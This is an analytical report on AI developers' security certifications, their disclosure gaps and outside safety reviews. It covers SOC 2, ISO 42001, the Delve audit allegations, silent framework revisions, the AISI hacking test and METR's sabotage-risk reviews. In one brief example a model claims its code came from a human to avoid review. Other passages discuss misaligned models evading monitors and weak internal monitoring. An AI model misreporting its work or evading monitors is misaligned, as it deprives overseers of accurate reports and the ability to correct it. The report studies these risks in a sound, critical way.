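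A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion, which can include reservations, and lists any tests that the controls failed. There is no pass mark, so two companies can display the same badge even if one report lists no failures and the other lists a dozen.

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines how a company manages security as a whole, including how it identifies risks, decides what to do about them and checks its own work. The certificate is short. KPMG (2024) gives the scope of its certificate for DeepCloud, a Swiss hosting company, in one line, "Cloud hosting and operation of DeepCloud's services". It also cites DeepCloud's Statement of Applicability, a separate document in which a company lists which of the standard's 93 controls it uses and justifies leaving out any others.

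Small differences in the scope line can change what a certificate covers. TÜV Rheinland (2023) certified the translation company DeepL for the "development" of its software as well as its operation. For an AI company, including that word could affect whether the auditor looked at the systems on which staff train new models.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is similar, but the auditor examines how the company manages AI. The standard requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. An auditor might ask who approved a model's release and whether that person had seen a risk assessment.

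The auditing of AI management is new. ISO and IEC published the standard for it, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Their requirements for the bodies that certify companies against that standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out only in 2025, after Google Cloud and Anthropic had announced their certificates. The UK's national accreditation service approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026.

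HIPAA has no official certificate. Before sending patient records to a chatbot, a hospital signs a business associate agreement that makes the chatbot's vendor contractually responsible for protecting them. OpenAI offers this agreement to customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare and to healthcare customers of its API, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Anthropic advertises a "HIPAA-ready configuration", and xAI asks interested customers to fill in a questionnaire. A hospital can sue if a vendor breaks the agreement, but offering one doesn't show that anybody has tested the vendor's protections.

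### What each developer claims

Developers describe these credentials loosely. xAI's *Security* (2026) calls the company "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre for details. Mistral writes that it "complies with" SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001, and provides copies of its reports on request. In these statements, neither company names its auditor or the products covered.

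Anthropic lists its credentials for commercial products only. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a more detailed table of products, and its *Security & privacy* covers the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The Google announcement, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024), names no individual products. Microsoft's entry in the table below comes from Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

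| Developer | Credential | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types I and II, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 | Business products and the API, with differences between products |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products and models |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | Google Cloud's system for managing AI |
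| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
| Meta | ISO/IEC 27001 | Meta Horizon managed services, a virtual-reality product |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type II | Not specified |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 | Not specified |
| DeepSeek | None named in its privacy policy | – |

Meta's certificate covers a product that has little to do with its AI models. According to the vendor index Efros, Meta provides no SOC 2 report for its Llama models, so a company that runs Llama on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud has to rely on the cloud provider's report. That report covers the servers and the provider's staff, but not how Meta built the model.

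In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) promises only "commercially reasonable" security measures. The words "GDPR Certification" at the end of the policy refer to the company that acts as DeepSeek's representative in Europe. They could be mistaken for a European privacy certificate, but having a representative does not require an auditor to inspect DeepSeek's security.

Buyers can also easily misread a listing in STAR, a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Grok's entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) is a questionnaire that xAI answered about its own controls, with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each question. OpenAI writes that the registry has "evaluated" its business products, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". These questionnaires can be useful, particularly because anyone can read them, but they are not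 audits.

### What falls outside a certificate's scope

Anthropic has a certificate from the state of Texas, which assesses cloud services before its agencies use them. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) is valid from April 2026 to April 2029 and describes what it covers, which makes it more informative than most public certificates.

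The description names two services, the API and Claude for Enterprise. The latter is the version for large organisations, which staff can use through a browser, a desktop app or the coding tool Claude Code. The individual plans, Free, Pro and Max, don't appear. Claude Code is therefore in scope when an engineer uses it through an employer's Enterprise account, but not through a personal Pro account. Anthropic limits its SOC 2 and ISO credentials in a similar way, and directs people on individual plans to a separate page.

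Anthropic promises not to train models on Enterprise customers' data, but it makes the same promise to API customers only "by default", which allows them to agree otherwise.

Both services run in what the description calls a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", meaning the systems that answer customers' requests. The description doesn't mention model weights or the computers on which Anthropic trains and studies unreleased models. The production environment must hold copies of the weights for Claude to work, and some of the audited controls, such as limits on staff access, probably protect them too. But the security features in the description are meant to protect customers' data.

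The scope of OpenAI's certification is harder to determine because its pages differ. OpenAI states on its security page that its ISO/IEC 27001 certification supports the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Its product table, updated in July 2026, also lists Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and for teachers. OpenAI may have widened the certificate's scope without updating the older text. A hospital considering ChatGPT for Healthcare should check the certificate itself, which OpenAI has made public.

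ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a service for running customer-facing agents, have only two of the three credentials in the table, which also includes the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. The consumer versions of ChatGPT aren't listed. They may well run on many of the same systems as the business versions, so being outside the audits' scope doesn't make them insecure. But someone who tells ChatGPT about an illness through a personal account can't rely on the audits that OpenAI advertises to hospitals.

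### Why "certified" does not mean "safe"

Manfra, who runs risk and compliance at Google Cloud, writes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives customers further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". This claims more than the standard covers, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's management process and puts no limit on what a model may do. A developer could assess the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon, record the result, assign a manager to monitor the risk, and release the model anyway. An auditor could still find that the process met the standard, even if the auditor disagreed with the decision to release the model.

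A certified developer's model can still show weaknesses in safety tests. Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and said it validated, among other things, rigorous testing to verify that its systems behave as intended. Yet Fable 5.1 scored only 60% on the API in Anthropic's long test conversations about self-harm. Anthropic found and published this weakness itself, as a good management process should lead it to do, but a buyer who saw only the certificate would not know about it.

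SOC 2 comes closer to what buyers usually want to know, but it is still weak evidence that a company is secure. OpenAI had a SOC 2 Type II report covering the year to June 2026, but Hacktron still got into its employees' accounts that September. An accountant who samples access records isn't trying to break in, so they may miss a flaw that a skilled attacker could find.

There is still a good case for certificates. Anda Bologa, in an analysis for CEPA, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and argues that it gives nervous corporate customers valuable evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI. Most scores in a system card come without evidence of any outside examination. Governments have also been slow to provide an alternative. The European Union, for example, has postponed some of its most demanding rules for high-risk AI until 2027 and 2028.

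Seeking certification can also improve a company. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave it a structure for managing risk, security and privacy. Synthesia benefits commercially from its credentials, but the claim is plausible, because a startup that has never written down who may open customer files will have to do so before an audit.

Buyers can compare certificates up to a point. Two ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rest on the same standard, so a purchasing team can rule out vendors that have none without studying each one's security. However, the certificates' scopes can differ widely, and with SOC 2 each company also describes its own controls, so comparing two vendors properly means reading both reports.

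Cost is another objection. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and a new European standard that helps them comply with EU law, because neither can replace the other. Large companies can afford both, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. A missing certificate may therefore reflect a small budget more than poor security, though that explanation is hard to apply to DeepSeek and Meta.

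Bologa also observes that the market is already deciding what counts as safe. This is worrying if customers accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of safety, because developers would have less reason to publish test results that might look bad. A company can't use its SOC 2 report to meet a demand for a safety audit under the White House accord or state law.

### The accusations against Delve

Certificates are worth little if the auditor doesn't do the work. The most serious recent accusations concern Delve, a startup that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. In March 2026, a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of fabricating evidence and drafting auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then signed with little or no checking. DeepDelver had investigated with people at other client companies.

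SOC 2 rules require the auditor to be independent, so whoever sets up a company's controls may not also certify that they work. DeepDelver alleges that Delve did both. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver's investigation found that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed.

According to DeepDelver's account of being a customer, Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that had never happened. It also provided a public trust page before the customer had done any work, and the page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that never took place. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 alone, then offered SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Paying the testers $30 an hour would have used the entire $6,000, leaving nothing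 for the auditors.

These remain allegations. By DeepDelver's own account, Delve's leaders denied them and blamed jealous competitors. The accounting commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, hadn't verified the claims but considered them specific enough to take seriously. Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, reports in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the startup programme that backed it.

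SOC 2 reports are confidential, which would have made such a scheme easier to hide. A customer who saw one report could not have known that hundreds of others contained the same sentences. People could compare the reports only after a spreadsheet with links to them leaked.

The clients DeepDelver names include Lovable, whose product uses AI to write software. Many people use models from Anthropic or OpenAI through startups like this, so their data pass through the startup's systems as well as the developer's. Even a sound audit of the developer does not protect data that the startup leaks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may also face legal liability if they relied on a certificate that turns out to be worthless.

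Some in the industry think the problem goes beyond one startup. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in this market, so it has an interest in making its rivals look careless. But auditors do have a conflict of interest, because the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, and may prefer one that is quick and undemanding.

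Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by finding out who the auditor was. Anthropic names Schellman as the auditor for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as Schellman's accreditor, so buyers can look up both. Meta accepts SOC 2 and ISO certificates as evidence from the outside developers who use its platform, but sensibly also asks about specific protections and judges the answers by its own criteria.

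### What developers disclose about protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Weight theft could undo most of the safeguards described in a system card, yet developers publish much less about preventing it than about protecting customers' data. A company could ask its SOC 2 auditor to treat weights as confidential information, but the public scope descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention weights.

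Anthropic gave one of the more detailed accounts in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit works because weights are very large files. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but nearly 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, which would give security staff much more time to notice.

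Anthropic designed those protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. A capable intelligence service might bribe an employee or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors don't simulate such attacks, so neither credential is good evidence that model weights are safe from them.

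Theft of model weights matters less when anyone can download them, as with Llama and many of DeepSeek's and Mistral's models. For closed models, the results of attempts to steal the weights would be better evidence than a certificate. Google's bug bounty covers model theft. OpenAI reports that independent testers regularly attack its infrastructure, but it doesn't disclose on its business security page whether they targeted the weights or how far they got.

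## What do developers leave out or change without notice?

Developers publish little on several subjects, including how they protect model weights. Some companies release models or agents without a card, and some loosen a published commitment without mentioning it. When a result is missing, outsiders often can't tell whether the company never ran the test or kept the result private.

### Late, short and missing cards

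The largest count of missing safety results covers nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results by launch. Results for the other 22 came out later, when people may already have been using the models.

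The companies may have tested more models privately. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and several people argued that US limits on computing power leave these developers with less of it for testing. A shortage of computing power could explain why a company runs few tests, or runs them late, but publishing a finished result takes almost none.

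Official testing doesn't supply the missing information, because customers can't use anonymous results to choose a model. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium risk. But CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports from its safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

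American companies also release products without cards. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for public cards for 14 widely used image and video generators. Midjourney, Pika, Luma, Runway's Gen 4.5 and xAI's Grok Imagine had none. Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 had cards, but they reported no tests related to children or explicit sexual content. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models covered child sexual abuse material. Buyers have no way of knowing whether a company has safeguards it doesn't document.

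The cards for the leading text models are long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, and Google's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has more than 90. Even the 319-page card for Fable 5 leaves a lot out. *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, though the card does describe the training data in general terms, such as "public and private datasets".

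Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic lists its changes at the front of each card. The day after publishing the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6. The summary of the Fable 5 card gave the alignment risk as "low" for 16 days before Anthropic corrected it to "very low", the rating in the main text.

One change to the Fable 5 card reflected a change in the product. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, and that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". An engineer could have received deliberately worse help without knowing. Two days later, Anthropic announced in the changelog that the safeguard now passed such requests to an older Opus model instead. Anthropic had disclosed the original safeguard, but only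 people who read the card would have known about it.

### Agents without their own card

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information available by the end of 2025. They chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that need little set-up, work through several steps without detailed instructions, and can change things outside the chat. Each product also had to have a large audience or a significant developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion.

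The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them about safety. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They did not test the agents.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Business agents were missing 66% of the safety information, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

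Most agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent's developer could point customers to the model's card. But that card can't cover choices the agent's developer makes later, such as whether the agent must ask before it pays for something. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users little chance to step in once it has started a task. In 2025, security researchers found that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself.

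The figure of four depends somewhat on what qualifies as an agent's own card, since the number is only two in one passage of the paper. The figure is also nearly a year old, and developers may have published more cards since, but a few more would not close the gap.

### Models used inside the company

A developer's staff can use a new model before the public does, including to write code for training the next one. A card published at launch comes too late to warn anyone about that use, and a model that the company never releases may not get a card at all. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures in four areas:

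| Area | Examples of what to disclose | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones, for example at hacking | Rivals could learn its research plans |
| Use | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work unsupervised | Rivals could copy its methods |
| Safeguards | How staff monitor the models, and whether they have tried to fool the monitors | Attackers could find weaknesses |
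| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company forbids | Weak procedures could damage its reputation |

If a company won't disclose all of this, Charnock and colleagues would have it start with the capability gap, the safeguards, the worrying behaviours it looks for and how it would respond to them, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a general report for the public, with redactions where necessary, and a more detailed private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. The public might learn that staff use a model to produce training data, for example, while a regulator would also learn which training systems use the data and how closely people supervise the work. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They prefer regular reports to an added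 section in each system card because internal use continues between releases.

Developers already disclose some of this. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic gives examples of mistakes its model made in work for the company. In one, to avoid a second review, the model tried to claim that its code came from a human. Such behavior makes the share of code that people review fairly important to know. But a few examples don't show how often these mistakes happen. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a company's report without access to its internal models.

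### Silent changes to safety frameworks

A company can also publish a promise and later weaken it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions made by seven of the developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what would trigger the action or how binding the commitment was. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

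| Developer | Revisions | Material changes | Clearly announced | Mentioned only in general terms | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 63 | 63 | 39 |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | No account published | – | – |

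Zhu's main figure, which excludes xAI, is that 64% of material changes were silent. This includes changes that a company mentioned only in general terms, for instance by reporting that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Companies did not mention 30% of the changes at all, and this figure is closer to what most people would mean by silent.

Google DeepMind had tied one threshold to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the number and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

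Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the broader measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies hide bad news on purpose. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new measures.

A serious limitation of the study is that nobody coded the changes independently of Zhu. Claude models assisted with the first round and carried out the reliability checks, even though Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. In one check, two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in general terms, but agreed 94% of the time on whether the company had mentioned it at all. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%.

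The rates also depend on the unit of text, and counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers them to 49% and 20%. Not every silent change is bad for safety. New commitments made up 57 of Meta's 81 changes, so at least ten of the 34 that Meta didn't mention were additions.

A simple fix is to publish a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, and the table leaves those five out. It did not do this for its largest revision, where it failed to mention 27 of 86 material changes. Zhu checked one of the marked-up revisions in full and found that the copy showed all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly describe two of them. Zhu would also require companies to list each material change and its direction, because a marked-up copy doesn't show which edits matter.

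### The case for withholding

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Charnock and colleagues accept that a detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around it. Rivals could learn of a new model from figures on computing power long before its release, and feel pressure to speed up their own work. Test questions lose their value if later models learn them in training. A company that had to publish every weakness it found might search less thoroughly for them.

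Child safety is one of the hardest cases. In the United States, it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material even to test a model, so developers use harmless stand-ins or avoid such tests. A missing result may therefore reflect the law rather than neglect. Kale and colleagues also note that cards describing each model's child-safety protections would help careful buyers choose a well-protected model but could help offenders find a weak one.

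I would not treat the two sides as equal.

Schools and app makers in the United States can't legally test whether a model will produce abuse material, so they depend on what the developer publishes much more than offenders do, who can try the models themselves. Most AI-generated abuse material already comes from open-source models, which suggests that offenders know which models to use without reading model cards.

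Some disclosures also help defenders without revealing much to offenders. In November 2026, OpenAI published test results for a classifier that detects abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this rare in a field where platforms rely on a few classifiers whose makers disclose very little. They argue that the results will help platforms use the tool well and improve it. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless images, for example, a platform that receives ten million images a day would face about 10,000 false alarms daily, and would need to know that to decide how many reviewers to hire. The error rate alone wouldn't show an offender how to avoid detection.

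### What secrecy does not justify

Companies can often protect sensitive details without withholding a whole document. They can redact a passage and give the reason, so that readers know what kind of information is missing. They can show the full text to a regulator or another trusted body, although the public then has to rely on that body's judgement. They can also delay publication. Charnock and colleagues, for example, suggest telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model is related to public ones, and everyone else shortly afterwards.

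Companies can reasonably delay publishing a specific detail, such as a jailbreak they are still fixing, but that doesn't justify releasing a model with no card. They can also state which version of a product they tested, when they tested it and which major risks they left out, without publishing the test questions or describing their filters. An agent's maker could do this in a page or two.

The case for secrecy is weakest for changes to safety frameworks. The old and new versions have both been public, so a list of the differences would give attackers and competitors almost nothing new. It would save everyone else from comparing dozens of pages to find which promises the company has dropped.

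## Who outside the company checks safety claims, and what may they publish?

Outsiders check developers' safety claims in two ways. Some test a model themselves, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. They can discover dangers that the developer missed, but they rarely learn how well the company supervises its own use of the model. Others review a document, such as a risk report, and judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. These reviewers usually have to trust the developer's account of its own experiments.

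Outside reviewers depend on the developer for access, and the developer often has some control over what they publish. "Externally reviewed" could describe four days of hacking tests or an investigation by people working in the company's offices.

### The terms testers work under

According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give outside testers up to three weeks. SecureBio had 18 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its hacking tests on the same model from November 10 to 13. A few days is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result or to check that the developer's fix works before the model goes on sale.

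The kind of access matters at least as much as the time. AISI tested a version with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which required OpenAI's help. With only the public product, it would mostly have learned how often the safeguards block hacking requests, and much less about how well the model can hack.

Payment can create the same conflict of interest as in SOC 2 audits, since a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with METR, a nonprofit that tests models and reviews risk reports, as well as with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A government body like AISI doesn't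 need a developer's fees but still relies on developers to provide their models before release.

Some testers publish their own results, which gives readers a second account to set beside the system card. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the security company breaks down its tests on real software and hardware by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
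| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. But the bottom row is still useful to anyone worried about the best-defended systems, and a single success rate would not show it.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes the test conditions along with the result. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the institute's hardest hacking test so far. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test, on a small, poorly defended network with a weak path built in for models to find. AISI gave Zero Energy stronger security and planted no such path.

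Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to last much longer.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
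| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating of both models. Its support is useful because the rating rests on judgement. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Breaking into a network with no planted weakness, without human help, comes fairly close to OpenAI's definition of that level.

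The test conditions limit what else the result can show. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this network could be as low as about 78%, and it could be different on other networks. AISI also warns that the results don't reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. It confirmed that the model is dangerous without safeguards, but this doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

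The report came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and SecureBio's came out a day later, so customers who had to decide on launch day could not read either.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The longest public series of reviews is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. METR has agreed every time that the risk was low or very low, but its opinion of the reports' arguments has varied a lot.

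| METR's review | Subject | What METR saw | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, staff interviews | Agreed, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Agreed, but found several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February risk report | Internal review, monitoring results, survey questions | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
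| October 2026 | Misalignment, August risk report | Internal version of the report only | Agreed as a best guess, but found the evidence far from adequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, discusses the risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The team wrote it as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and published METR's review alongside it.

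METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains in detail how the reviewers worked. They read the unredacted report and an internal Anthropic team's critique of it, then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its argument depended on. They followed up in writing and in calls. For instance, they asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

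For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR then judged whether the company had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed, which makes the review easy to challenge. For example, Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the model could be doing some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. It considered this unlikely, and not a significant sabotage risk in such a limited model.

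METR also objected to smaller steps in Anthropic's argument, such as citing the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR thought this was very weak evidence, which seems right, because a model can be easy to trick and still be a capable programmer.

Anthropic revised its report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, a few of them new. Someone who read only the final review would not know how many problems METR had found in Anthropic's first draft. In 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of both the Opus 4.6 report and the February risk report, and recommended the reviews of the originals.

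In the March review, METR focused on whether Anthropic's alignment tests would detect misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some mild misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

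The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

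A customer who read only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have missed most of this.

### What the public version left out

METR's October 2026 review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

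The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Besides relying on its models' good behaviour, Anthropic claims in the August report that people or safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment, and it describes its monitoring of internal use in an appendix. If that monitoring is weaker than it looks, public readers will have too much confidence in the claim.

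Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of a monitor's failures could help someone evade it. But the redactions made the company look better than the full evidence did. A year earlier, METR had found no such problem. It judged the redactions at that time small and justified on balance, and named the only ones that affected its assessment.

The public still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is, but there is one other piece of evidence of weakness. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks in 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested the safeguards directly, so it did not depend on Anthropic's description of them.

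Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, and did neither. It deserves some credit for that, given how critical the review was. But the veto right is still a problem for readers, because a company could use it and leave no public sign that the review had existed.

### New terms, and more redactions

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as part of a wider commitment to outside assessment it made in September. Under the new terms, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

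The first results appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

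METR therefore had much deeper access than before, but could pass on a smaller share of what mattered. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, but outside scientists can't examine it to form their own interpretations.

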